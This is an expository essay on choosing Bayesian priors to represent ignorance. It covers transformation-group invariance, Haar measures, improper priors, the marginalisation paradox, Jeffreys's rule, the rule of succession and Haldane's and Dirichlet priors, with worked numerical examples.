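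Performing h₁ and then h₂ turns x into 1 − √(1 − x²), which moves every point between 0 and 1 toward 0 and carries each of the ranges onto the next one down. An invariant prior would therefore have to give equal probabilities to infinitely many ranges, which is the same difficulty we met with the integers. Each transformation undoes itself when repeated, so averaging any density with its transformed version gives a prior that is invariant under that transformation. The contradiction appears only when we require invariance under both, much as Norton's two reflections of the line together produce a shift.

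Norton argues that greater ignorance gives us more transformations under which our prior must be invariant, just as it gave us more partitions in the older paradoxes. He again blames the assumption that ignorance takes the form of a probability distribution, but it is also unclear whether anyone is ever in a position to accept both transformations.

### Too many symmetries or too few?

In 1973, Jaynes suggested that, from the standpoint of invariance, it might be better to call the problem of wine and water overdetermined. People usually consider it underdetermined, he wrote, because nothing tells us which quantity should have a uniform density. But he argued that the problem leaves so much unspecified that the group of transformations is too large for any solution to be invariant under all of them. He called it a major weakness of statistical practice that nobody seemed to know how to formulate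 problems that are neither underdetermined nor overdetermined, or even how to tell whether a given problem is either.

Jaynes didn't say which transformations he had in mind, but it is easy to find two that conflict. In his version, the fraction of wine lies between 1/2 and 1. If we know nothing more, we might accept reversing the scale of fractions, so that 60% wine changes places with 90%. An invariant prior then makes the mixture as likely to be above three-quarters wine as below. We might equally accept reversing the scale of ratios of water to wine, which run from 0 to 1. The middle ratio, 1/2, means two-thirds wine, so the mixture must also be as likely to be above two-thirds wine as below. Mixtures between two-thirds and three-quarters wine must then have zero probability. Except at the ends of the range, the second reversal always gives a mixture with less wine than the first does,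 so Norton's proof applies and no prior is invariant under both.

But we also know that one end of the range is pure wine and the other is an equal mixture of wine and water, and both reversals exchange them. The problem is overdetermined if we ignore this difference. If we count it as part of what we know, neither reversal is a symmetry. The group then contains only the identity, so every prior is invariant and the problem is underdetermined.

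Norton and Swanson differ in the same way about a number between 0 and 1. Norton finds no acceptable prior, whereas Swanson finds every prior acceptable. Norton treats the numbers as arbitrary labels for a magnitude, so h₂(x) is as good a label as x. Swanson counts the arithmetic of the numbers as part of our knowledge, which distinguishes each number from every other. If x is the fraction of a glass that is wine, then h₁(x) = 1 − x is the fraction that is water, but h₂(x) = 1 − √(2x − x²) isn't the fraction of anything in the glass. So someone who knows what x measures may have good reason to accept h₁ and reject h₂.

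Swanson's rule is also awkward, because defining a new term can change the probabilities. Suppose c is the unknown number between 0 and 1, and we define d as 1 − c. Each is then 1 minus the other, so we can exchange them, and c must be as likely to lie below 1/2 as above it. Other self-inverting definitions give other results. One of Swanson's examples exchanges the range from 0 to 1/3 with the range from 1/3 to 1, so c has probability 1/2 of lying below 1/3.

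Swanson replies that the definition changes the problem. The new language describes two numbers that are reflections of each other, without showing which was the original. The result therefore applies to a number that is equally likely to be the original or its reflection.

Adding a second definition doesn't produce Norton's contradiction. Swanson shows this with an unknown c that can be 0, 1 or 2. If we define d by exchanging 0 and 1 in c, the rule makes those two values equally probable. Adding e, defined by exchanging 0 and 2 in c, removes this result instead of making all three values equally probable. When d is 0, e is 1, but when c is 0, e is 2, so c and d are no longer interchangeable. Similarly, if we define both of Norton's redescriptions in one language, each name stands in a different relation to the other two, and no exchange leaves our knowledge unchanged. The rule stays consistent,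 but what it implies depends on the language in which we state the problem, as Keynes's condition depended on what we call a country.

Norton observes that Jaynes's 1973 admission is missing from the chapter of *Probability Theory* that reuses most of the 1973 paper. He finds in its place Jaynes's argument that "complete ignorance" is too vague until we list the transformations. Norton calls this argument circular, because it dismisses cases of great ignorance on the ground that Jaynes's methods can't handle them. But Jaynes had already made the argument in 1968, so he didn't invent it to replace the admission.

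The argument is also reasonable, as long as we choose the transformations based on what we know. It is harder to combine with Jaynes's claim that every circumstance a problem leaves unspecified defines an invariance. On that view, we don't choose the transformations, and the less a problem specifies, the more transformations its solution must be invariant under.

*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) offers a way to accept all the transformations without contradiction, by separating two attitudes to a bet and its transformed version. Someone may have a reason to be indifferent between the two bets, or she may have no reason to prefer either. Only the first attitude requires her to value them equally. A Bayesian who must always have exact probabilities has to treat the second attitude as if it were the first. Someone who can leave her probabilities open can hold the second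 attitude for every transformation at once. But only one state of belief allows this, and in it she won't pay more for any bet than the least it could return.

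## Which priors follow for an unknown location, scale or rate?

An astronomer measures the position of a star along a line, and each reading x differs from the true position μ by a random error. If the error has the same distribution wherever the star is, the density for a reading has the form h(x − μ), where h is the density for the error. Changing μ shifts this curve along the axis without changing its shape, so μ is a location parameter.

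Suppose that she knows nothing about μ. A colleague measures from an origin b units further back, so his number for the position is μ′ = μ + b. Let f be her density and g his. A shift doesn't stretch the axis, so the transformation equation is g(μ + b) = f(μ). If neither of them knows anything that singles out an origin, they must use the same function, and we get

f(μ + b) = f(μ) for every b.

The density is therefore constant.

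A scale parameter σ stretches a distribution instead of shifting it. For example, σ could be the typical size of an unfamiliar instrument's errors. If the colleague's unit is a times smaller, his number is σ′ = aσ, and a strip of width dσ becomes a strip of width a dσ. The transformation equation is g(aσ) = f(σ)/a, and if f and g are the same function,

f(aσ) = f(σ)/a.

Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/σ.

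Jaynes derived the prior for a rate from two observers, Mr. X and Mr. X′, whose watches run at different speeds. They count the clicks of a Geiger counter, which come at an average rate of λ per unit of time on Mr. X's watch and λ′ on Mr. X′'s. When Mr. X′ reads a time t′, Mr. X reads t = qt′. Both must expect the same number of clicks in the same interval, so λ′t′ = λt and λ′ = qλ. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, their priors are the same function f, which gives f(λ) = q f(qλ). The solution is f(λ) ∝ 1/λ.

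### What the density 1/λ means

The area under 1/λ between two rates is the logarithm of their ratio, so the range from 1 to 10 has the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, or from 0.001 to 0.01. A flat density would give the range from 10 to 100 ten times the weight of the range from 1 to 10. D'Agostini, in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, thinks that a flat density doesn't match what physicists believe when they look for rare events such as proton decay. Their uncertainty is often spread about equally over several orders of magnitude, and they know that if protons decayed very fast, there would be no life.

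The choice of prior matters most when there are few data. After three clicks in ten minutes, the posterior mean for the rate is 0.3 per minute with the 1/λ prior and 0.4 with a flat prior. After 300 clicks in 1,000 minutes, the means are 0.300 and 0.301.

The total area under 1/λ is infinite, so the density gives only relative weights, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the posterior. This weakens the argument from the two watches. If Mr. X uses a flat density, converting it to the other watch gives another flat density, and the two men reach the same posterior. Any power of λ works equally well. Kass and Wasserman point out that there are many more such "relatively invariant" priors than strictly invariant ones.

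One reason to insist on strict invariance appears when we cut the priors off so that each totals 1. If the density is proportional to 1/λ between one millionth and one million, doubling all the rates changes no event's probability by more than 0.025, and a wider range makes the change smaller. With a flat density between 0 and one million, doubling the rates moves half of the probability above the old limit, however high we set that limit. Among the powers of λ, only 1/λ can give a probability distribution that almost doesn't depend on the unit.

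Jeffreys had recommended the density 1/θ for every positive quantity θ, but Jaynes showed that being positive isn't enough to justify it. If μ is an unknown location, we can define a positive number θ by μ = θ − 1/θ, and μ covers the whole line as θ runs from 0 to infinity. The flat density for μ becomes 1 + 1/θ² for θ. This gives the range from 1 to 2 a weight of 1.5 and the range from 2 to 4 a weight of 2.25, whereas 1/θ would give them equal weights. The density 1/θ is right only if multiplying the quantity by a constant leaves our knowledge unchanged.

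### Location and scale together

Usually the astronomer knows neither the star's position nor the size of her errors. The density for a reading is then h((x − μ)/σ)/σ. For this case, Jaynes used the transformation

μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, x′ − μ′ = a(x − μ).

A small rectangle with sides dμ and dσ becomes one with sides dμ and a dσ, so its area grows by a factor of a. Equating the two priors gives

f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ).

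Setting a = 1 shows that f doesn't depend on μ. The remaining equation is the one for a single scale parameter, so f is proportional to 1/σ.

But this isn't an ordinary change of units and origin. When we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply each reading by 1.8 and add 32. In general, x′ = ax + b, which turns μ into aμ + b and σ into aσ. Both sides of the rectangle now grow by a factor of a, and the condition becomes

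f(μ, σ) = a² f(aμ + b, aσ).

Again f can't depend on μ, but this time it is proportional to 1/σ².

The table shows what each transformation with a = 2 and b = 0 does to the rectangle in its first row.

| Rectangle | Weight under 1/σ | Weight under 1/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| μ from 0 to 1, σ from 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| after Jaynes's transformation: μ from 0 to 1, σ from 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| after a change of units: μ from 0 to 2, σ from 2 to 4 | 1.39 | 0.50 |

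We can't require strict invariance under both a change of units and Jaynes's stretch. Changing the units and then reversing Jaynes's stretch has the combined effect of stretching μ while leaving σ unchanged, and no weighting of the line is invariant under both stretches and shifts.

Jaynes defined complete ignorance as a state of knowledge that a change of scale and a shift of location don't alter. This definition fits either transformation. His equation for x′ contains μ, so nobody could use it to convert actual readings without already knowing μ. It is better read as describing a second experiment, with the star somewhere else and errors a times as large. Someone may well regard the two experiments as equivalent, but they would have to judge that the star's position has nothing to do with the size of the errors. A change of units only relabels the same readings, so it looks like the safer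 symmetry, leaving aside Norton's doubts about arguments from units. The phrase "unknown location and scale" therefore doesn't determine the group, although Jaynes held that a carefully stated problem does.

### Left and right Haar measure

We can write each reading as x = μ + σz, where z is a standardized error. Each pair (μ, σ) is then a transformation that stretches the line by σ and shifts it by μ. These transformations form a group in which order matters. For example, doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, but adding 1 first and then doubling gives 8.

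We can therefore combine (μ, σ) with another transformation in two ways. Changing the units of x applies the new transformation last and gives (aμ + b, aσ). Replacing z by az + b applies it first and gives (μ + bσ, aσ). This describes the same curve by different landmarks, such as the point one standard deviation above the mean instead of the mean. Mathematicians call a weighting that is invariant in the first way a left Haar measure and one that is invariant in the second way a right Haar measure. Here the left one is 1/σ² and the right one is 1/σ. Jaynes shifted μ by b instead of bσ, but his transformation multiplies areas in the (μ, σ) plane by the same factor as the second one, so he got the same prior, 1/σ. For shifts alone or stretches alone, the order doesn't matter, so the two measures are the same.

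According to Kass and Wasserman, the argument that gives a flat prior for a single location leads to the left measure when extended to such groups, but statisticians generally prefer the right one. One reason is that it gives better predictions. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution, and the astronomer has taken two readings and wants the probability that a third will fall between them. Each of three independent readings is equally likely to be the middle one, so in the long run the last reading falls between the first two 1/3 of the time, whatever μ and σ are. For any two different readings, her probability is exactly 1/3 with the right measure, 1/σ, but 1/2 with the left measure, 1/σ².

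Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, cite a general theorem behind this agreement. If the problem has a suitable transformation group, the right Haar prior makes predictive probabilities match long-run frequencies for every prediction region that transforms along with the data. *Constructing and extending n = 1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (2026) restates a result about decisions. If the losses respect the symmetry and the group is transitive on the parameters, the right Haar prior also gives the best decision rule among those that respect the symmetry.

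The left measure does worse as the number of unknown locations grows. Suppose we weigh n stones of unknown weight twice each on the same balance, and all the readings have the same unknown σ. A change of units rescales all n weights and σ, so the invariant prior is 1/σⁿ⁺¹. Kass and Wasserman show that the resulting estimate of σ² approaches half the true value as n grows, whereas the estimate from the prior 1/σ approaches the true value.

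These are good reasons to use 1/σ, but they concern how well the posterior performs, not what an ignorant person knows. The right Haar prior also isn't always unique. Kass and Wasserman give an example from Peter McCullagh about the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If a set of readings follows a Cauchy distribution, so do their reciprocals. One optician might record the focal lengths of lenses and another their powers, which are the reciprocals. Each would use 1/σ for their own readings, but the second optician's prior, translated back into focal lengths, is 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)). This is Keynes's puzzle about a quantity and its reciprocal again, except that each prior now comes from a symmetry group. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) calls the right Haar prior "standard and broadly agreed upon" for models with a symmetry group. It also allows for models with more than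 one such group, and its main theorem about these priors applies equally to all of them.

### Priors with an infinite total

The constant density, 1/σ and 1/λ are all improper. Jaynes defended such priors partly by arguing that complete ignorance is an idealisation and that the invariant form holds only over a limited range.

This defence works when the data make the exact limits irrelevant. After three clicks in ten minutes, it hardly matters whether we cut 1/λ off at one click per million minutes or one per trillion. But if we hear no clicks in an hour, our answer depends mainly on the lower limit, which we may have chosen carelessly. The posterior is then proportional to e^(−λ)/λ, which has infinite area near zero. If we cut it off at one click per million hours, the probability that the rate exceeds one click per hundred hours is 0.31. If we cut it off at one per trillion hours, the probability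 is 0.15.

The posterior is proper if the prior times the probability of the data, added up over all values of the unknown, is finite. With the prior 1/σ for an unknown location and scale, this requires at least two different readings from a normal distribution. Two identical readings, which rounding can easily produce, leave infinite weight near σ = 0, so the posterior is still improper.

An improper posterior can be hard to notice. Kass and Wasserman describe a model in which several groups have different means, and τ measures how much the means vary. The natural-looking prior 1/τ gives an improper posterior here because the data never quite rule out τ = 0. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) repeats a warning from James Hobert and George Casella that a computer simulation can produce reasonable output even when no proper posterior exists.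 Using a very wide proper prior instead may not help, since the answer may then depend on its width.

The other defence, which Jaynes considered more constructive, was that an improper prior is only a first step. To apply maximum entropy to a continuous quantity, he replaced the usual sum with

H = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is a base density. Without m, the result would depend on which quantity we used. If all we know is that x lies between two limits, maximising H gives a prior proportional to m, so m has to represent complete ignorance. Jaynes took it from the transformation group. For example, if we know only that a rate is between 1 and 100, the base 1/λ gives a probability of 1/2 that it is below 10. For a location, a constant base together with a known mean and variance gives a normal distribution.

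Kass and Wasserman object that choosing m is almost as hard as choosing a prior, which makes the method rather circular. Invariance can remove the circularity, but only if we know which group to use. The result may still be improper. For example, if we know only the average of a rate that could be any positive number, the method gives a density proportional to e^(−cλ)/λ, which again has infinite area near zero.

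### The marginalisation paradox

Improper priors can cause problems even when the posterior is proper. In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published many examples of what they called marginalisation paradoxes, in which two ways of calculating the same posterior give different results. Lindqvist and Taraldsen explain one of the simplest examples.

A radioactive source clicks at an unknown rate φ, and a second source clicks θ times as fast. Suppose we want to know θ, which is either 1 or 3 with prior probability 1/2 each, and that φ has a flat prior. Let x be the waiting time for the second source's first click, y the waiting time for the other source's, and z = y/x.

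Anna knows both waiting times. When she averages over φ, her posterior weight for each value of θ is proportional to θ/(θ + z)³, so her answer depends only on z. Ben knows only z, whose density is θ/(θ + z)² whatever φ is, so he uses that as his weight. Although it seems that they should agree, when z = 1 Anna's probability that θ is 1 is 8/11 and Ben's is 4/7. Changing Ben's prior for θ can't remove the disagreement, because the correction he needs depends on z. Such a conflict is impossible with proper priors.

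Jaynes wrote that the paradox "seemed to threaten the consistency of all probability theory". According to *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law*, his main reply was that his critics had reasoned intuitively about infinite quantities and that a careful calculation with limits would show that the two statisticians had used different prior information.

We can test this by cutting off the flat prior for φ at 500. Anna's answer then depends on x. If z = 1, her probability that θ is 1 is 0.73 for x = 1 and 0.40 for x = 0.001. Ben's is still 4/7, which is the average of Anna's possible answers, weighted by how probable each x is when z = 1. Their answers don't contradict each other, because Anna knows x and Ben doesn't. Jaynes was right to look for the solution in finite priors.

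But raising the limit doesn't make Anna's original formula reliable. With a limit of 5,000, we expect the sources to be ten times faster and the waiting times ten times shorter, and she gets 0.40 for x = 0.0001. As the limit rises, the formula becomes accurate for any fixed x, but the values of x we should expect keep getting smaller. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* traces the whole dispute to this difference. Both sides agreed that an improper prior must stand for a limit of proper ones. Jaynes kept the data fixed while taking the limit, whereas Stone required the posterior to be accurate on average over the data each proper prior would lead us to expect.

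The conflict disappears if we use 1/φ, the prior that the argument from the two watches gives for a rate. Anna's weight becomes θ/(θ + z)², the same as Ben's. Lindqvist and Taraldsen consider this more of a coincidence than an explanation, because every range of z still has infinite weight and their theory doesn't allow conditioning on such a quantity. But Stone's test favors 1/φ. If we cut the prior off at both ends and then widen the range, the cutoffs affect a smaller and smaller share of the data we should expect.

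The same is true in general for problems with only shifts or only changes of scale, which include the most common uses of improper priors. For the larger symmetry groups of multivariate statistics, *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* finds strong evidence that posteriors meeting Stone's requirement rarely exist. It concludes that the paradox still seriously challenges the idea that each state of information has its own prior.

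### Jeffreys's general rule

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that doesn't require the problem to have any symmetry. It uses the Fisher information,

I(θ) = −E[d² log p(x | θ)/dθ²],

where E is the average over the data we would expect if θ were the true value. The information is high where a small change in θ makes a large difference to the data. Jeffreys made the prior proportional to √I(θ). If we describe the unknown by another quantity φ, the information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, which is exactly the Jacobian. We therefore get the same prior whether we apply the rule to the side of a cube or to its volume, as long as the data are the same.

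As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows, the rule gives a constant for a location and 1/σ for a scale, in agreement with the transformation groups. For a rate, the prior depends on the experiment. If we count clicks for a fixed time t, the information is t/λ and the prior is 1/√λ. If we wait for a fixed number of clicks, the information is proportional to 1/λ² and the prior is 1/λ. Suppose the third click comes just as ten minutes are up. The posterior mean is 0.35 clicks per minute if we planned to stop after ten minutes, and 0.30 if we planned to stop at the third click. Kass and Wasserman note that statisticians generally consider this kind of dependence undesirable, because the plan doesn't change how well each rate fits what we observed. The argument from the two watches gives 1/λ under either plan.

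For a normal distribution with unknown location and scale, the general rule gives 1/σ², the left Haar measure. Jeffreys found this unacceptable. With k unknown means, the rule gives 1/σᵏ⁺¹. Given the same sample mean and pooled variance, 30 readings would then leave us no more uncertain about a given mean when we estimate ten means than when we estimate one. He decided to judge location and scale independent and treat them separately, which gives 1/σ. Jaynes's transformation reflects the same judgment, since it stretches σ without stretching μ. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) also derives 1/σ for this model, starting from losses.

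According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys thought in his later work that if several rules for choosing a prior were equally good, scientists could pick one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He didn't claim that logic permits only one prior for each state of ignorance.

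## Which prior describes ignorance of a chance?

Let θ be a bent coin's chance of landing heads, meaning the proportion of heads in a long series of tosses. For a given θ, a particular series of n tosses with r heads has probability θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ. If we can't tell which side the bend favors, swapping heads and tails leaves our knowledge unchanged. The swap turns θ into 1 − θ, so the prior must be symmetric about 1/2, and the first toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. But infinitely many priors are symmetric about 1/2, and once we have seen a toss, they can give different probabilities for the next one.

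### The rule of succession

The English clergyman Thomas Bayes and, after him, Laplace chose the flat density, f(θ) = 1. The posterior is then proportional to θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under that curve. For whole numbers j and k, the area under θʲ(1 − θ)ᵏ from 0 to 1 is j!k!/(j + k + 1)!, so the average is

[(r + 1)!(n − r)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!] = (r + 1)/(n + 2).

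This is Laplace's rule of succession. After three heads in four tosses, it gives 4/6 for another head.

According to *Exchangeable Testing Against an Unknown Benchmark* (2026), Bayes defended the flat density by showing that it makes every number of heads from 0 to n equally probable in n tosses. Because this defence concerns something we can count, it doesn't depend on whether we describe the coin by θ or by some function of θ. But it still applies the principle of insufficient reason, now to the possible counts. For two tosses it gives each number of heads a probability of 1/3, as in the urn example that Carnap used against Keynes.

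Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces two centuries of argument over the formula, much of it about the sunrise. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. His critics have seldom quoted his next sentence, in which he says the number is far greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The rule is for someone who knows only that the event has happened n times.

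### The unlabelled jar

Jaynes thought the rule of succession raises probabilities too slowly even for such a person. A chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and has no idea whether it dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves, and she concludes at once that the rest will too, but the rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving.

The uniform prior does worse with general laws. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). However large n is, this probability falls toward zero as m grows. The logician Augustus De Morgan, quoted in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), calculated that if 100 instances have agreed with a law and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) concludes that under a continuous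 prior even perfect evidence can't justify a universal law.

Zabell attributes this to what he calls the "hidden baggage" of the flat prior. If all N + 1 possible numbers of successes in N trials are equally probable, then the prior probability that all N succeed is 1/(N + 1). For large N, we have therefore assumed from the outset that the law that every trial succeeds is almost certainly false.

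### A population in total confusion

Jeffreys had suggested giving more weight to chances near 0 and 1. Jaynes looked for a transformation group that would determine how much more. He was uneasy about treating f(θ) as a probability of a probability, so he imagined a large population instead. Each member assigns a definite probability θ to the trial's success, and these probabilities differ because the members have read different newspapers. f(θ) then describes the distribution of θ across the population.

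Now everyone receives the same piece of evidence E. Let a be the probability of E if the trial will succeed, divided by its probability if the trial will fail. Bayes' theorem multiplies each person's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by a, so a belief θ becomes

θ′ = aθ/(1 − θ + aθ).

If a = 3, for example, 1/4 becomes 1/2, and 1/2 becomes 3/4. Jaynes called the population totally confused if the update doesn't change the number of people with beliefs in any given range. A population with evenly spread beliefs fails this test. Half its members start below 1/2, but after evidence with a = 3, only the quarter who started below 1/4 are still below 1/2.

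The derivation follows the two-step method. The people between θ and θ + dθ move to a strip of width dθ′ = a dθ/(1 − θ + aθ)², which gives the transformation equation. Requiring the same function before and after gives

a f(aθ/(1 − θ + aθ)) = (1 − θ + aθ)² f(θ).

Set θ = 1/2 and write t for a/(1 + a), which can be any number between 0 and 1. The equation becomes f(t) = f(1/2)/[4t(1 − t)], so the density must be proportional to

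1/(θ(1 − θ)).

Multiplying the odds by *a* adds log *a* to their logarithm, so the evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same distance, and only a flat density is unchanged by every such shift. As *Applications of the Beta Distribution Part 1* (2013) notes, 1/(θ(1 − θ)) is the flat density for the log-odds, expressed in terms of θ. *The Bayesian Way* uses the same two scales to illustrate the old difficulty that the principle of insufficient reason doesn't tell us whether to be indifferent over the chance or over its log-odds. If we accept Jaynes's group of transformations, we should be indifferent over the log-odds.

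Statisticians call this Haldane's prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that Jeffreys had derived it in a book eight months earlier.

### What Haldane's prior predicts

After r successes in n trials, the posterior is proportional to θʳ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ⁻¹. Its mean, which is the probability of success on the next trial, is the observed frequency r/n. Jaynes thought this result would agree with the intuition of everyone who had studied such trials.

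The formula needs at least one success and one failure because the prior is improper, with infinite area near 0 and near 1, and a run of successes removes only the infinity at 0. In the chemist's case the posterior is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which still has infinite area near 1. Jaynes welcomed this because nearly all the weight then lies next to θ = 1, as the chemist's inference seems to require.

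How close she gets to certainty depends on where we cut off the prior. If we allow only chances between one in a thousand and 999 in a thousand, the next sample dissolves with probability 0.86. With limits of one in a million and 999,999 in a million, the probability is 0.93, and with equivalent limits at one in a trillion, it is 0.96. *Applications of the Beta Distribution Part 1* lists the choice of cutoff as an outstanding issue for the approach. Jaeger also reports an objection by John Skilling, that the prior stays improper when the observations may be mistaken. If an instrument sometimes records successes as failures and failures as successes, no series of readings rules out either θ = 0 or θ = 1, so both infinities remain.

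The jar is also a doubtful example of ignorance. The chemist generalises from one sample because she knows that samples of a single compound usually behave alike. De Morgan had already explained such confidence by a strong prior belief that uniform laws govern phenomena. Nobody would conclude from a single head that a bent coin always lands heads, yet Haldane's prior treats the coin and the jar the same way.

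We can put that belief into the prior directly, as Haldane did in the same 1932 paper by giving the general law its own share of the probability. (Confusingly, *Exchangeable Testing Against an Unknown Benchmark* uses the name "Haldane's prior" for a mixture of this kind.) In one version that Wagenmakers and colleagues describe, "every sample dissolves" and "no sample dissolves" each get probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is spread evenly over all chances. After one sample dissolves, the law that all do has probability 1/2, and the next sample dissolves with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. After ten dissolve, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.99. This prior is proper, treats dissolving and not dissolving alike, and makes the chemist's knowledge explicit.

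### One success and one failure

If we start from Haldane's prior, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and see one success and one failure, the posterior is flat, like the Bayes-Laplace prior. Jaynes therefore took the Bayes-Laplace prior to describe the knowledge of someone who has seen one of each. He wrote that it is appropriate when we know that both results are physically possible, and that Haldane's prior describes a "pre-prior" state in which we aren't sure even of that.

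Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, had a related idea. He held that the first appearance of an event shows only that it is possible, and he began his calculations with the second. But Price used the flat density after just one appearance, whereas Jaynes needed a success and a failure.

Knowing that both results are possible seems less informative than having seen both, because it rules out only θ = 0 and θ = 1. Seeing one of each in two trials is also evidence against a chance of one in a thousand, which would produce that result in about one of every 500 pairs of trials, compared with one of every two for a fair coin.

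For a fixed number of tosses, Jeffreys's general rule gives a third prior, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It lies between the other two and gives the same predictions as Haldane's prior would after half a success and half a failure.

| Prior | Next success after r in n | After 1 in 1 | After 3 in 10 | After 10 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat (Bayes-Laplace) | (r + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.917 |
| Jeffreys | (r + 1/2)/(n + 1) | 0.750 | 0.318 | 0.955 |
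| Haldane | r/n | tends to 1 | 0.300 | tends to 1 |

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) examines why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance give different answers from the same data. The difference hardly matters for a long series with many results of each kind, but for a single sample from a jar, the choice of prior largely determines the answer.

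### A die of unknown bias

A die has six unknown chances, θ₁ to θ₆, which add up to 1. The usual priors for them are the symmetric Dirichlet priors, whose density is proportional to

(θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄θ₅θ₆)^(α−1).

The weight α is a positive number. The flat prior has α = 1, Jeffreys's prior has α = 1/2, and Haldane's is the improper limit as α goes to 0. If a face has come up m times in n rolls, its probability on the next roll is (m + α)/(n + 6α), as though we had seen every face α times before the first roll.

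All 720 rearrangements of the faces leave each of these priors unchanged, so every positive α gives 1/6 on the first roll. After a single 3, however, the probability of another 3 on the next roll is (1 + α)/(1 + 6α).

| α | Another 3 after one 3 | Another 3 after thirty 3s in 100 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| tends to 0 | tends to 1 | 0.300 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.292 |
| 8 | 9/49 = 0.184 | 0.257 |
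| very large | about 1/6 | about 1/6 |

Symmetry between the faces determines the probabilities for the first roll, but not how fast to learn from it. The 9/49 in the fourth row is also the probability of a repeat for the electronic die with one favored number, but there the die's fault gave us a reason to learn that fast.

In the 1920s, the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson first postulated that every possible set of totals is equally probable, which extends Bayes's defence of the flat prior and gives α = 1. For two rolls, it makes "two 3s" as probable as "a 3 and a 5 in either order", each with probability 1/21. He soon replaced this with a weaker assumption, that the probability of a face on the next roll depends only on the number of rolls so far and how often that face has come up. If the order of the rolls also doesn't matter and no sequence is impossible, then either the rolls are independent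 or the prior is a Dirichlet. Zabell stresses that α can still be any positive number.

Even the weaker assumption excludes some reasonable opinions. For the die with a weight under an unknown face, a 6 lowered the probability of a 1 more than that of a side face, so the probability of a 1 depended on which other faces came up, which cannot happen with a Dirichlet prior.

We could try to fix α by requiring the same answer however we group the outcomes. The choice α = 1 fails this test. Merging faces adds their weights, so "not a 3" has weight 5, and the chance θ of a 3 has density 5(1 − θ)⁴, which isn't flat. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) makes the general point that a flat prior stops being flat when we merge outcomes. After one 3, the flat prior over six faces gives another 3 a probability of 2/7, while a flat prior over just "3" and "not 3" gives it 2/3.

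Only α = 0, Haldane's prior, is unaffected by merging, since adding zeros gives zero. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* accepts this but rejects the prior because, after a run of identical results, it predicts the same result with "unacceptably overconfident" certainty. Before the first roll, the formula gives 0/0, so the prior agrees with every grouping partly because it gives that roll no definite probability. We recover the original 1/6 only if we keep the weights on the six faces equal as they approach zero.

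Peter Walley instead uses a set of Dirichlet priors that share a fixed total weight s, divided among the faces in every possible way. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* credits this approach with giving the same results under different descriptions. Before any data, the probability of a 3 can be anything between 0 and 1. After one roll that lands 3, it lies between 1/(1 + s) and 1. This avoids choosing a partition, but s controls how fast we learn, and symmetry doesn't determine s either.

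### The dispute over many outcomes

Jaynes derived his prior for two outcomes. *Bayesian approach to clustering real value, categorical and network data* (2008) and *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) extend the argument to any finite number of outcomes. For a six-sided die, evidence about the next roll multiplies a person's probability for each face by a constant specific to that face, and we then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a distribution of people's beliefs stays the same under every such update, its density must be proportional to 1/(θ₁θ₂…θ₆), which is the Dirichlet formula with α = 0.

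Jaeger also arrives at Haldane's prior, but without the confused population. The argument uses the traffic count, in which some assistants count vehicles and others count people. Jaeger argues that if the project leader is completely ignorant of the shares, learning which method an assistant used shouldn't change what the leader expects to find on the count sheet. The prior must then stay the same when the method is switched, whatever the average loads are, and only Haldane's prior meets this condition.

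Jaeger concedes that for any argument from a story, including Jaynes's, someone could tell another story that leads to a different group of transformations. He relies instead on his theorem about transformations that preserve zeros and mixtures, so anyone who wants a different invariant prior must use transformations that don't preserve both. But the theorem doesn't cover cases with only two outcomes, such as a coin toss. In those cases, any increasing function that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself preserves both, so the theorem doesn't single out Jaynes's transformation.

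The traffic story also assumes more than it seems to. The leader presumably knows that a bus carries more people than a bicycle, so for any given traffic the buses' share is larger when people are counted. To expect the same figures from both methods, whatever the average loads, he needs a prior with an infinite total. No probability distribution over roads that carry all three kinds of traffic would give that result.

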